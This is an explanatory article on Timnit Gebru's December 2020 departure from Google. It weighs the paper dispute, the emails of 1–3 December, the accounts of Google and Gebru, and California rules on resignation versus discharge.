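# Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in December 2020: resignation or firing

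## The paper dispute and the messages of 1–3 December 2020

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the social harms of artificial intelligence. She joined Google in September 2018 and, with Margaret Mitchell, led its Ethical AI team, a research group of about a dozen people. Her employment ended on 2 December 2020, about two weeks into a dispute with her managers over a paper on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to process and produce language. Google told its staff that she had resigned, but Gebru said that Google had fired her.

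Both sides rely on the same few emails. On 1 December Gebru wrote to a vice-president, Megan Kacholia, setting conditions and saying she would leave at a later date if they were not met (the conditions email). She also wrote to the internal mailing list Google Brain Women and Allies, criticising how Google had treated her and her paper (the list email). Kacholia replied on 2 December, refusing the conditions and accepting what she called Gebru's resignation.

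### Gebru and the managers above her

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa, came to the United States as a teenage refugee, worked on audio circuits at Apple and earned a doctorate at Stanford (Simonite, 2021, *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, WIRED). While at Microsoft, she published a study with Joy Buolamwini showing that commercial software that guesses gender from photographs of faces was nearly perfect on white men but highly inaccurate on Black women. The study made her one of the best-known researchers in her field.

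At Google, Gebru reported to Samy Bengio, a veteran researcher at Google Brain, the AI laboratory that included her team. Kacholia, vice-president of engineering at Google Research, ranked above Bengio and reported to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research. Gebru and Mitchell considered Bengio an ally, and he played almost no part in the decisions that followed.

There was friction well before the paper. In late 2018 Gebru posted to the same Women and Allies list about "toxic men" and the lack of senior women and, by Simonite's account, was soon in a meeting with Dean and a human resources representative. In an interview on 14 December 2020, Gebru told MIT Technology Review that when Google was later considering making her a manager, Bengio had to ask her, on behalf of others, whether she knew that a manager represents Google and can be fired for things. Her story gives some background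 to Kacholia's later complaint about how a Google manager should behave.

### The disputed paper

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" is a survey with no new experiments. Gebru wrote it with Mitchell, three more members of their team, the linguist Emily M. Bender of the University of Washington and one of Bender's graduate students. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) describes four risks from an early draft, which had 128 references. First, training large models takes a lot of electricity and money, so rich organisations get most of the benefit, while climate change harms marginalised communities most. Second, the training text comes from the internet in quantities too large to document, so it includes racist and sexist language and leaves out people who are rarely online. Third, research on systems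 that manipulate language without understanding it takes effort away from work on understanding or on smaller, better-chosen data sets. Fourth, fluent machine text can mislead people, by design or by accident. The draft cites the case of a Palestinian man who was arrested after Facebook mistranslated his "good morning" as "attack them".

Many people at Google knew about the paper. Gebru told Dean about it in October, and he replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She had also told the communications department. According to Vice, she submitted the paper for internal review on 7 October and got approval the next day. Dean later objected that one day was too little notice. The authors then sent it to the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which Gebru had helped to found. Gebru wrote in the list email that more than thirty researchers had the draft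 for comment. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints the email in full.

### From the order to the reminder

The dispute began on the Thursday before Thanksgiving. Most of the detail comes from Gebru's list email and interviews, and from Simonite, who drew on Gebru's recollections and notes.

- Thursday 19 November. At about 2 p.m. Pacific time an invitation appeared in Gebru's calendar for a meeting at 4:30, with no subject that anyone would tell her. In the meeting Kacholia told her to retract the paper by Friday 27 November, or else to remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues. Kacholia said that product leaders and others inside the company had found the work unacceptable, but was vague about why. Gebru cried. "It's not even a discussion," she said of the order in NPR's *Google Researcher Discusses Departure* (2020).
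- Thursday 26 November, Thanksgiving. Kacholia had given Bengio a document listing the paper's faults, with instructions to read it to Gebru and not to send it. He read it to her that day. As Gebru remembered it, the document held no specific edits. Its unnamed authors complained that the paper handled topics "casually" and was too bleak, and claimed that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. Google's later explanation for the secrecy was partly that managers feared she would spread the feedback around the company. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page answer.
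- Friday 27 November. On the day of the deadline she sent Kacholia the answer, under the title "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google". She defended the paper, asked how she might revise it, and called for a wider conversation in Google Research about respect for researchers. In the covering email she hoped for "further conversation rather than just further orders".
- Saturday 28 November. She left on a cross-country road trip that she had planned beforehand.
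- Monday 30 November. Kacholia wrote to ask for confirmation that Gebru had either retracted the paper or taken the names off it. By Gebru's account Kacholia did not engage with the six pages at all. Gebru, by then in New Mexico, asked on Twitter whether anyone was working on whistleblower-style protection for researchers in ethical AI, and wrote of "censorship & intimidation".

### The conditions email

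Gebru answered the reminder on Tuesday 1 December by emailing her conditions to Kacholia. The full text of that email does not appear to be public. Platformer published the list email and Dean's message to staff, but not this one. Gebru said on the night of Wednesday 2 December that she could not post the list email because Google had closed her work account, and presumably she could not post the conditions email either. This account therefore relies on paraphrases of it, some by people with a stake in the outcome.

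The fullest list of conditions is the one that members of her team published the following Monday, as quoted in Silicon UK's *Support Grows For ‘Fired’ Google AI Expert*. They number three:

1. transparency about who had been involved in calling for the retraction;
2. a series of meetings with the Ethical AI team;
3. an understanding of what research Google would find acceptable.

They add that Gebru asked for a longer conversation about the details after her vacation. Dean's version, in his email to staff on 3 December, is narrower and sounds harsher. He mentions "a number of conditions" but specifies only a demand to know everyone he and Kacholia had consulted and the exact feedback. Simonite reports two conditions: an account of who had reviewed the paper and how, and a more transparent review process for future work. All three versions include the demand to know who was behind the decision,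 so it was certainly in the email. The other conditions are less certain, though the team's third and Simonite's second may well be the same request.

Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google met the conditions, according to a tweet of hers reproduced in Silicon UK's *Google Fires AI Researcher Timnit Gebru*. Removing her name was part of what Kacholia had asked for, but Gebru did not say in the tweet what would happen to her colleagues' names.

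In the same tweet, Gebru summarised what she had said would follow a refusal: "if not then I can work on a last date". *Ousted Black Google Researcher*, an NPR report carried by Alabama Public Radio, says she proposed discussing "a last date" with her manager. Simonite writes that she would leave once she had time to make sure her team would not be too destabilised, and Dean writes that she would "leave Google and work on an end date". The strongest wording comes from an interview she gave to Bloomberg on 3 December, carried in BusinessLIVE's *Google head of ethical AI fired over research paper* (2020), which says she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion of the paper and its handling.

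These accounts are reasonably consistent. Gebru made her departure conditional on a refusal and left the date open, and none of the accounts gives a day or month. The word "resign" is the Bloomberg reporters' paraphrase and does not appear in the few words that reporters quote from the email.

### The list email

Gebru wrote to the Women and Allies list on the same Tuesday, under the subject line "Silencing Marginalized Voices in Every Way Possible", according to an Associated Press report carried by NDTV (2020). Platformer published the full text of her message.

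She began by explaining that she had stopped writing to the list after being harassed over her earlier posts. She returned because two colleagues were drafting a document about the hiring of women. Their part of the company had hired about 14% women that year. She wrote that Bengio had hired 39% and had no incentive to do so. She advised the drafters to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference". In her view, diversity targets, mentoring schemes and further discussion would achieve nothing while leaders faced "zero accountability" for the results.

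In the middle of the email, Gebru tells the story of the paper, mostly in the second person ("Imagine this"). She describes the unexplained meeting, the deadline in a holiday week, the confidential document that her manager could only read to her, and the detailed answer that was ignored. She asks whether anyone else on the list has ever received feedback on a paper through a confidential document to human resources, or whether this only happens to people like her. She does not name Kacholia. She also says that she and a colleague had earlier hired lawyers who threatened to sue Google, and that the company gave her an "impact award" the next day.

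She ended by proposing that people who wanted change focus on holding leaders accountable and consider what pressure could come from outside the company. Her example was the Congressional Black Caucus, which she believed had started forcing technology companies to report their diversity figures.

In the email, Gebru told colleagues to stop a kind of diversity work and encouraged them to look for outside pressure on Google. She mentioned neither leaving the company nor the conditions she had put to Kacholia.

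### Which email went first

Reports disagree on which email Gebru sent first. Both Silicon UK articles say she stated her conditions after the list email went out. Simonite says Gebru sent both emails on Tuesday and calls the conditions email the first. The Bloomberg interview doesn't settle the order, since the reporters join the two with "meanwhile".

The list email is the easier one to date. Kacholia, writing on Wednesday, said Gebru had sent it "last night", and the Associated Press also dates it to Tuesday. Platformer's date, in the previous week, is too early, because Gebru complains in the email that her managers ignored her detailed answer and again ordered her to retract the paper. She sent that answer on Friday 27 November, and the renewed order came on Monday 30 November.

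Nobody seems to have published a time for the conditions email, but Simonite's order, which puts it before the list email, is still more likely. He had interviewed Gebru and was reconstructing the week at length, whereas Silicon UK was summarising other outlets' coverage within days of the event and hedged the relevant sentence with "reportedly". Also, if both emails went out on Tuesday and the list email went out that night, there was little time left to send the conditions afterwards. However, Simonite's "first" could just be the order in which he describes the emails.

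### Kacholia's reply

Gebru received Kacholia's reply on Wednesday 2 December. She posted what she called "the exact email" on Twitter that night, and Heavy's *A Top Google AI Researcher Says She Was Fired Because of Email* has the longest copy of it.

Kacholia thanks Gebru for making her conditions clear, then refuses two of them: "We cannot agree to #1 and #2 as you are requesting." Gebru must therefore have numbered the conditions in her email. If the team's later list keeps the original numbering, Kacholia was refusing the conditions about the names and the meetings. She does not mention a third condition.

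She then accepts Gebru's resignation on Google's behalf, writing that the company respects "your decision to leave Google as a result". She treats the conditional statement in Gebru's email as a decision triggered by the refusal. She does not ask whether Gebru still wants to leave or propose a date to discuss.

Kacholia then writes that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects". The reason she gives is Gebru's email the previous night to "non-management employees in the brain group", not the paper. She says parts of that email, which she does not specify, showed behaviour "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", and that Google is therefore accepting the resignation "immediately, effective today".

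In the remaining lines, Google said that it would post Gebru's final pay cheque to her address on file and that its HR department would arrange the return of her equipment after her vacation.

WIRED printed a shorter version of the email. In Simonite's article the refusal reads "We cannot agree as you are requesting", without the numbers, which makes it look like a rejection of everything Gebru had asked for. His quotation about the earlier end date matches hers, and his quotation of the complaint about the list email drops only two words. More importantly, he quotes neither sentence in which Kacholia accepts a resignation, and describes the email in his own words as "casting her out of Google". A reader of the WIRED article alone would know that Google maintained Gebru had resigned, but not that Kacholia's email had described it that way.

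Gebru's text is more reliable. She posted it within hours, and she could still read the original because Kacholia had sent it to her personal address. Nearly every word Simonite quotes is also in her version, so he most likely shortened the same email. The Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) mistakenly attributes the reply to Dean, while BusinessLIVE's version of the same interview attributes it to Kacholia.

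### How Gebru found out

Gebru first heard the news on Wednesday evening in Austin, Texas, when one of her direct reports messaged her, "You resigned??" She then checked her personal inbox and found Kacholia's reply. Kacholia had written to Gebru's whole team to say that she had accepted the resignation, bypassing Bengio, who according to Vice did not know of any resignation.

Google had also closed Gebru's work account. She announced this and her departure in a single Twitter post, which begins, "I was fired by @JeffDean for my email to Brain women and Allies." But in the tweets that followed she wrote, "No one told me that I was fired," and gave the text of Kacholia's email. She had named Dean because Kacholia reported to him and she could not imagine Kacholia acting without his clearance. She also wrote, "I hadn't resigned", and said that she had asked for simple conditions first and had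 told Google she would respond after her vacation. When Business Insider asked her for comment for *One of Google's leading AI researchers says she's been fired in retaliation*, she pointed to a tweet saying that she needed to talk to a lawyer.

Some reports date these tweets to 2 December and others to 3 December, probably because of time zones. Bloomberg's *Google’s Co-Head of Ethical AI Says She Was Fired for Email* (2020) dates them to late Wednesday night, 2 December in the United States, and Columbia Journalism Review gives the same date. Silicon Republic, an Irish site, gives 3 December, as does the copy of the first tweet on NDTV's page. Austin is six hours behind Dublin in winter, so anything Gebru posted after 6 p.m. Austin time would be dated Thursday in Ireland. Rappler says she was on Google's staff only "until Tuesday", which conflicts with Kacholia's email, sent on Wednesday,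 that made her departure effective the same day. Dean emailed staff Google's account of the departure on Thursday morning.

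## Google's account and Gebru's account

Jeff Dean gave Google's account in an email to employees on the morning of Thursday 3 December (Dean's staff email). He then posted it online, as MIT Technology Review (2020) reported the next day. Gebru gave her account on Twitter and, later that month, in interviews with MIT Technology Review and NPR. The two accounts agree on the order to retract the paper, her conditions and Google's refusal. They differ on whether her email setting out those conditions was a resignation and on why Google acted as it did.

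### Dean's staff email

In the text that Platformer published, Dean writes that Google reviews everything its researchers submit to outside venues and needs two weeks to do so. He says Gebru and her co-authors shared their paper a day before its deadline and submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' comments. By his account, a "cross functional team" then reviewed the paper, found that it "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored too much relevant research, and explained this to the authors. Dean takes joint responsibility with Kacholia for the final decision.

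Dean writes that Gebru replied with conditions for continuing to work at Google and said she would otherwise leave and work on an end date. Google would not meet the conditions. "We accept and respect her decision to resign from Google," he writes.

The best case for Google is that Gebru chose to leave. A company can decide which papers carry its name, and Kacholia's order left Bender and her student free to publish without their Google co-authors. Gebru wanted to know who had criticised the paper, but journals and conferences usually keep reviewers' names secret too, so that reviewers can be frank. She was a manager, and she told a vice-president in writing that she would leave if Google refused. Google was entitled to refuse, and it could then reasonably take her at her word. It had no duty to talk her out of leaving.

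Dean adds that he feels bad that hundreds of employees got an email from Gebru that week "telling you to stop work on critical DEI programs" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and he asks them not to stop. His summary of her email is a bit broad, since she explicitly advised them to stop writing documents and pressure leaders instead.

However, Dean tells staff that Gebru had proposed to work on an end date, but doesn't mention that Google then picked the date itself and made it the same day. Kacholia had given the list email as the reason for the hurry. Dean mentions that email only after discussing the resignation, and doesn't connect the two. Someone who read only his message could easily think that Gebru had left on terms she proposed.

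He also doesn't explain why Gebru could not have the reviewers' feedback in writing. Google later told Simonite that this was partly because it feared she would spread the feedback around the company. That fear had some basis, since Gebru described the affair to a large mailing list five days after Bengio read the feedback to her. But most of what she told the list about the paper was a complaint about the secrecy, so her email is weak evidence that the secrecy was wise.

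### The two-week rule

Gebru's team answered Dean on Monday 7 December in a letter published by Google Walkout for Real Change, the employee group behind the 2018 walkouts over sexual harassment. They wrote that authors submitted close to half of papers for internal review with a day's notice or less. The letter also cited internal Google data showing that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41% came after it. If "most" means more than half, fewer than one in ten came earlier. Vice's *Google's Firing of an Ethics Researcher Shows the Limits* gives some of the figures behind the letter.

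These figures come from people arguing Gebru's side, using data that outsiders can't check. But several other researchers also told Bloomberg that Google did not enforce the policy evenly at the time (*Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*, April 2021). Nicolas Le Roux, a Google scientist, wrote on Twitter on 3 December 2020 that the easiest way to discriminate is to make strict rules and then choose when and for whom to enforce them.

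Both sides are probably right that Google had a two-week rule and that its researchers routinely ignored it. Dean acknowledges that the paper had approval when the authors submitted it, but does not say who approved it.

The dates weaken his complaint further. Gebru sent the paper for review on 7 October, so a full two-week review would have ended on 21 October. Kacholia gave the order to retract on 19 November, more than four weeks later. Because of the short notice, Google lost the chance to object before the paper went to the conference. But the short notice doesn't explain why Gebru then had only eight days, in a holiday period, to withdraw it.

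### The missing research

Dean says, for example, that the paper discussed the environmental impact of large models but disregarded later research that had made them much more efficient, and that it raised concerns about bias without covering recent work on reducing bias.

He repeated both in a public statement on Friday 4 December, but now granted that the paper raised valid points. O'Brien, reporting for the Associated Press, quotes him as writing that the paper had "some important gaps", which made Google uncomfortable about putting its name on it. Information Age's *Google sacks AI expert over research paper* (2020) also quotes his argument that a paper that highlights risks without showing developers how to understand and reduce them "misses the mark".

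This is a better argument than the one in the staff email. Kacholia had offered the option of removing the Google names, which would not have fixed the paper if it had been unfit to publish. Her offer is consistent with an objection to Google's affiliation with the paper. The paper was also a survey, and leaving out relevant work is a more serious fault in a survey than in a report of a new experiment.

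Gebru replied that Google's managers were not treating the authors as experts. She told MIT Technology Review that the authors had sent the draft to many of the people it cited, and that she had deliberately picked people who had built large language models, people who worked on understanding and reducing bias in them, people who used them, and people likely to disagree with the paper. The authors had collected the comments in a document and planned to work through them. She distinguished a reviewer who points out a missing citation from an unnamed group of senior people with the power to stop the research.

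Some evidence supports her view that this was not a normal review. Le Roux wrote that Google had always checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Google Walkout for Real Change complained that the authors got no written feedback and no chance to revise the paper. Simonite writes that AI researchers expect a complaint about citations to lead to a revision. The efficiency complaint concerned one of the paper's eight sections. Dean raised it so often that some colleagues joked about engraving "I have an objection to Parrots section three" on his tombstone.

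The conference's reviewers later accepted the paper, which suggests that the gaps weren't serious enough to disqualify it by academic standards. Google could still set stricter standards for work under its own name, and Dean was standing by his criticism in April 2021, according to Bloomberg. Gaps in a paper are a reason to reject it, but Dean did not present them as a reason for Gebru to lose her job, because on his account she had resigned.

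### Whether Google changed its position

Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, wrote to the whole company on 9 December. Axios' *Google CEO's memo on AI expert's ouster draws fire* (2020) quotes him saying that the reaction to "Dr. Gebru's departure" had led some people to question their place at Google. He said he was sorry for that and took responsibility for restoring their trust. He also promised to review the circumstances, including how Google could have "led a more respectful process", according to an Associated Press story in ClickOnDetroit's *Google CEO says company will review AI scholar's abrupt exit* (2020).

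As that story points out, Pichai called the departure neither a firing nor a resignation. He wrote that Google had to accept responsibility for the fact that a prominent Black woman with immense talent "left Google unhappily". The Next Web's *Backlash intensifies* (2020) quotes a tweet by the AI researcher Mark Riedl, who called this wording a weird way to say "fired". Jack Clark, who also works in AI, complained that Pichai made the firing sound like the weather, something that had just happened.

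Gebru was also unhappy with Pichai's apology. She thought he regretted how things had played out but not what Google had done to her, and she saw "no plans for accountability". She also objected to his mention of "de-escalation strategies", which she thought cast her as an angry Black woman. Her reading of the apology seems right, because in the passages that reporters quote, Pichai apologises for the doubts her departure caused among staff and leaves the decision itself to the review.

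The review ended on Friday 19 February 2021. Google would not disclose what it had found, according to Axios' *Google tweaks diversity, research policies following inquiry* (2021), but Dean announced several changes in a memo to staff:

- Google would tie the pay of vice-presidents and those above them partly to diversity and inclusion goals.
- It would streamline the process for publishing research.
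- It would hire more staff to work on keeping employees. CNN reports that this meant more than doubling their number.
- It would introduce new procedures for "sensitive" employee exits, including a review by human resources.

Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and that he was sorry. He also regretted that Gebru's "exit" had led some people to question their place at the company. Researchers would get firmer guidance on Google's research priorities. A Google source later told Simonite that this meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics.

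The new exit procedures suggest that Google thought it had handled Gebru's exit badly. But a company can mishandle a resignation as well as a firing, and neither the word "exit" nor an apology for insensitivity means that Google accepted her account. Pichai avoided the word "resignation" and Dean later apologised for the handling, but Google never withdrew the claim in Dean's staff email that she had resigned. In June 2021, Simonite wrote that the company still maintained this.

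### Gebru's account

"They're saying I resigned, but I obviously didn't," Gebru told NPR. By her account, the email setting out her conditions was part of a negotiation, and her last date was to be discussed after her vacation. Google answered within about a day, while she was travelling, and treated the date as already settled.

The way Gebru found out strongly supports her account. She learned of her supposed resignation from one of her direct reports, whereas people who resign normally know before their staff do. Her work account had been closed, so she could not use it to correct any misunderstanding. On this view, Google ended her employment on a date it chose and for a reason it gave, and merely described this as "accepting" her resignation.

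Gebru told MIT Technology Review that she hadn't expected her job to end this way. She had thought managers might make her miserable enough to leave. She expected them to argue over particular wording in the paper, because communications and policy staff had "watered down" her team's results in the past, so she kept asking whether they wanted her to add or remove a section. She called the closing of her work account "ruthless" and said that Google treated people guilty of gross misconduct better, giving them $80 million and a nice exit. She seems to have meant the payout, reported as $90 million, that Google gave an executive accused of sexual misconduct.

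Gebru told NPR that her "best guess" was that managers "had been looking for a reason to terminate me", largely because she spoke up and because of the kinds of papers she wanted to write. She was less sure in the earlier interview, where she said that she was still trying to work out what had set events off. She doubted that the paper was the whole explanation. She believed that Bengio had protected her until then and had suffered somewhat for it. She thought Dean must have signed off on the process but could not imagine him starting it, and she suspected certain vice-presidents, whom she did not name.

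There had been enough conflict to make this plausible. Bloomberg reports that in late 2018 Gebru and a colleague told their bosses about sexual harassment allegations against a researcher in Dean's group. About a month later Dean put the man in charge of a significant new project, and the following July he fired him for "leadership issues". Google said it had begun investigating as soon as it received the reports. In spring 2020 Gebru wanted to study whether skin tone affected how well pedestrians were detected by the system of Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars. Her team spent months in meetings before it could go ahead. Some colleagues also found her difficult. One Google researcher told Simonite that her behaviour was "very far outside the norm".

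On the other hand, Dean had helped her get a promotion that same year. His one suggestion for improvement was that she help people building large language models work in line with Google's AI principles, and that advice was part of the reason she worked on the disputed paper. This makes it seem unlikely that Dean had long planned to get rid of her, though other executives may still have wanted her gone. One Google employee told Simonite that resistance grew as research got closer to search and advertising, and others suspected a turf war with teams that had closer ties to Google's products.

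Google's motive remains a guess, as Gebru said herself, but her main claim, that Google fired her, doesn't depend on it. Google could have fired her because it lost patience with her on 2 December, without having planned to.

### Her colleagues' support

Bengio, her direct manager, said publicly that he was stunned. According to Gebru, he was "horrified" and told her that this was not how Google treated researchers. His reaction matters more than most because he was the obvious person to arrange an end date with her, and nobody had asked him to. He resigned from Google in April 2021 and moved to Apple.

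The Ethical AI team coined the word "resignated" for what Google had done to Gebru. Margaret Mitchell, who had received Gebru's email setting out her conditions and saw no resignation in it, announced the word on Twitter, as The Next Web reported. On NPR, Gebru agreed with the presenter that being resignated means someone else announces your resignation when you haven't resigned. The serious point behind the joke is that an employer can't accept a resignation the employee never offered.

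On 16 December Alex Hanna, a researcher on the team, sent Pichai and other executives a second letter on its behalf. Eidelson and Bergen (2020), in *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*, quote its description of a "short-sighted decision to fire and retaliate". The team wanted Google to:

- offer Gebru a return at a higher level than before;
- have Dean and Kacholia apologise to her;
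- take Kacholia out of the team's reporting line, because "we have lost trust in her as a leader";
- commit publicly to academic integrity;
- train managers in racial literacy.

Mitchell even drafted an apology for Dean to give, according to Bloomberg, but Google and Gebru never reconciled.

In an essay on the affair, Mitchell described Google as "firing Dr. Timnit Gebru and calling it a resignation". She blamed racism, sexism, and a hierarchy in which the people at the top could push through badly thought-out decisions. She also objected to Dean's public verdict on the paper, which she thought demeaned Gebru as a scholar. She and Gebru had recently become staff research scientists, a rank she compared to academic tenure, and they had thought it gave them some job security. Mitchell assumed that Gebru was fired and wrote mainly about why that was wrong, so her essay adds little evidence on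 whether Gebru was fired or resigned.

Google suspended Mitchell in January 2021 after she used a script to search her work email for examples of discrimination against Gebru. It fired her on 19 February, the day Dean announced the end of the review, for what it called multiple violations of its code of conduct and security policies, including taking confidential documents.

By 15 December, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called the dismissal "unprecedented research censorship" and retaliation, according to MIT Technology Review. Probably few of them had read the email in which Gebru set out her conditions.

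## The points that decide between resignation and firing

Much of the dispute is about whether the conditions email was itself a resignation. It also matters who chose the date of Gebru's departure, what part the list email played, and who at Google made the decision. California's rules for telling a resignation from a dismissal depend on much the same facts.

### Whether the conditions email was a resignation

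Dean and Gebru give similar accounts of the email. In both, Google's refusal of her conditions comes first, followed by her departure on a date still to be arranged. But Dean wrote that Gebru "would leave Google", which makes her departure certain once Google refuses, whereas Gebru tweeted that she "can work on a last date", which could be an offer to discuss leaving. Simonite's account is closer to Dean's because he also writes that she would leave, though he describes the email as a deal she offered to end the dispute.

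Gebru's interview with Bloomberg gives Google's account more support. In the copy on NDTV's site, she "would plan to resign after a transition period" unless there was more discussion. Kahn (2020), in *Google ethics researcher’s departure renews worries the company is silencing whistleblowers*, retold the interview in firmer terms, writing that she would "resign and leave following a transition period" if Google would not address her concerns. Kahn's version leaves out "plan", which matters because someone who plans to resign still has to do it. Both are paraphrases, but Gebru evidently described the email to a reporter, a day after losing her job, as a warning that she might leave.

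Mitchell was a close ally of Gebru, but she had also received and read the email. The Next Web reported that she tweeted on 8 December that she hadn't realised this was the message Google meant, because Gebru "didn't even mention resignation". She also denied that Gebru had made Google choose between meeting her demands and losing her. That denial is hard to reconcile with Gebru's own tweet. Mitchell's claim about the wording is easier to believe, since Gebru could well have written about a "last date" without using the word "resign".

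However, people can resign without using the word. On Google's reading, Gebru had decided to leave if it refused her conditions, with only the timing left open, and Google then refused them. On Gebru's reading, she was negotiating and expected an answer she could respond to, but Kacholia's reply ended the discussion. Misbar's *Google's Prominent AI Researcher Resigned*, which cites public statements but not the email, sides with her and rates the claim that she resigned as misleading, because threatening to resign is different from resigning.

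Gebru's reading fits the paraphrases better, because most of them describe something she would do later, after a refusal and a transition. But Google's reading would be much stronger if the email turned out to contain a sentence like "if you refuse, I am resigning, and we can agree on the date".

### The end date

Even if the conditions email was a resignation, Google, not Gebru, chose 2 December as the date it took effect. Kacholia wrote that Gebru's employment should end "faster than your email reflects", so she knew that Gebru meant to stay for a while. In the text Heavy printed, Kacholia accepts the resignation twice, first without a date and then "immediately, effective today".

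Google could argue that the date matters little. Employers often send people home on the day they resign, especially managers who have access to internal systems and are in open conflict with their bosses. Someone who gives a month's notice has still quit if her employer pays her for the month but doesn't let her work.

Gebru had not named a date, and she wanted time to prepare her team and discuss the details. In that time, Google could have agreed to some of her conditions, or she could have changed her mind. Google ruled out both by ending her job immediately.

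Bengio, by contrast, announced his own resignation in an email to staff on 6 April 2021, and his last day was to be 28 April, according to Grant, Eidelson and Bass (2021), in *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group*. Most people would expect a resignation to look like this, though one case does not establish Google's usual practice.

Whether Google paid Gebru for any time after 2 December is also relevant. Kacholia promised a final pay cheque but did not say what period it would cover. Google's payroll records would show that period.

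### The part played by the list email

On Google's account, the list email affected only the date: Kacholia had already accepted the resignation one sentence before she mentioned it.

Gebru thought that Google had fired her for the list email. The employees' petition, which Heavy quotes, calls the email a "pretext". Either explanation would make her departure a firing, but she might have kept her job, at least for a while, by not sending the email if it was the real reason, whereas Google wanted her gone anyway if it was a pretext.

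Kacholia's reply gives some support to Gebru's claim that she was fired, because Kacholia criticized her conduct as a manager, and employers commonly fire managers over conduct. But Kacholia used that criticism to justify the date of Gebru's departure, and she did not write that Google would have dismissed Gebru for the list email alone.

If Gebru had sent only the conditions email, then by Kacholia's own reasoning she would have stayed at Google for some time after 2 December. If she had sent only the list email, Google would have had no resignation to accept, and Kacholia would have had to choose between disciplining her, dismissing her and taking no action. Nobody outside Google knows which Kacholia would have chosen. So even on Google's account, the list email explains why Gebru lost her job that day, but she might still have lost it later if she hadn't sent that email.

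Messages between Kacholia, Dean and human resources on 1 and 2 December could help show whose account is right. A draft accepting Gebru's resignation, written before Kacholia saw the list email, would support Google's account. If nobody had discussed a resignation until Kacholia saw that email, Gebru's explanation would be much more plausible.

### Who made the decision

It is unknown whether Dean approved Gebru's immediate end date beforehand. Kacholia signed the reply and wrote "we" throughout without naming anyone else, and Gebru only inferred that Dean had cleared it. Dean clearly stood behind the outcome by Thursday morning. His staff email, which Platformer published, mentions a "decision that Megan and I ultimately made", but he means the decision about the paper. On the departure, he writes only that "we" accept Gebru's decision to resign. Simonite reported on the case at length but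 could not establish who had decided to stop the paper, or why Gebru's predictable resistance led to "a snap decision to eject her".

The evidence about Bengio is better. He wrote on Facebook that Google had removed Gebru without consulting him, according to Silicon UK's *Google Research Manager Resigns After Recent AI Firings*. The Ethical AI team made the same complaint in its letter to Pichai, accusing Kacholia of going around their direct supervisor. NPR's report *Google AI Team Demands Ousted Black Researcher Be Rehired And Promoted*, carried by WCLK, adds that the team wanted Google to stop calling the departure a resignation. Data Center Dynamics reported that Alex Hanna, who sent the letter, had tweeted that it was "incredibly wild" to hear from a vice-president that her boss had resigned when she hadn't.

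Kacholia almost certainly bypassed Bengio, Gebru's line manager. This counts only moderately against Google, because Gebru had addressed the conditions email to Kacholia, who as a vice-president could reply to it herself. But leaving Bengio out makes more sense if Kacholia had already decided there would be no handover for him to plan.

### At-will employment

Gebru lived in the San Francisco Bay Area, so California's rules most naturally apply, although she was in Texas that day. Most employment in California, as in most of the United States, is "at will". Section 2922 of the state's Labor Code, quoted in Justia's *CA Labor Code § 2922* (2024), allows either side to end a job that has no fixed term "on notice to the other". According to the California Chamber of Commerce's advice page *May I fire someone based on at-will status?*, no advance notice is necessary unless the two sides have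 agreed otherwise.

If Gebru had an ordinary at-will contract, either she or Google could have ended her employment on 2 December without notice. Google's right to end it immediately therefore doesn't show that she resigned.

Whether Gebru resigned or was fired still matters legally. CalChamber warns employers that at-will status won't protect them from most claims of wrongful termination, discrimination or retaliation. Someone who resigned usually has a harder time with such a claim because she first has to show that her employer forced her out. Google therefore had a legal reason to call her departure a resignation, but that does not show that Kacholia or Dean chose the word for that reason.

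### California's rules on quits and discharges

Claims for unemployment benefits often depend on who ended the job. Under *Cal. Unemp. Ins. Code § 1256*, published by Casemine, workers can't get benefits if they quit without good cause or were discharged for misconduct. California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which runs the benefits system, publishes guidance on telling quitting from discharge, based on past decisions of the state's appeals board. Nothing suggests that Gebru claimed benefits, so the guidance is used here only as an illustration.

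The basic test in California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 5* is who the "moving party" was, meaning the person who set in motion the events that ended the job. If the worker wants to continue and the employer refuses, the employer is the moving party. If neither wants to continue, the moving party is whoever acts first to end the relationship. EDD tells its officials to pay little attention to who started the conversation. Gebru was the first to mention leaving, but Kacholia's email ended her employment. Under this test, Gebru's mention of leaving counts for little unless her own email was a resignation.

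**Was there a resignation?** Under California EDD's *Voluntary Quit VQ 135*, a "clear and unequivocal resignation" makes the worker the moving party, and the employer can take it at face value. In *Morgan v. Unemployment Ins. Appeals Bd* (1992, on Justia), Morgan's resignation counted as voluntary because it came before the company had taken any action. These rules help Google if Gebru's email was a clear resignation.

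In the past case closest to Google's position, a woman resigned, effective when her employer found a replacement. After she missed three days, the employer told her not to come back because it would handle her work without her. The board held that she had quit, even though the timing had depended on her employer. But she had already resigned and only the date was open, whereas Gebru's condition concerned whether she would leave at all.

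In the Kelley case, heard by a California appeal court, an employer argued that a worker had in effect quit because her emails imposed preconditions. She replied that the employer should have checked whether she would report for work. According to Midpage, a legal research site, the appeal court upheld the trial court's finding that she had not quit. Kacholia did not check whether Gebru would report for work either. But the appeal court deferred to the trial court on disputed facts, so the case does not establish that setting conditions can never amount to quitting.

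**Did Google cut the notice short?** Suppose that Gebru did resign. EDD then asks whether the employer ended the job before the date the worker had announced, and whether she lost wages as a result. Two of its cases show the difference:

- A worker gave notice on 24 October that she would leave on 15 November. Her employer let her work only until 31 October and did not pay her for the rest. The board called this a discharge.
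- A worker gave notice on 21 December that she would leave at the end of the month. Her employer sent her away on 26 December but paid her until the end of the month. The board called this a quit.

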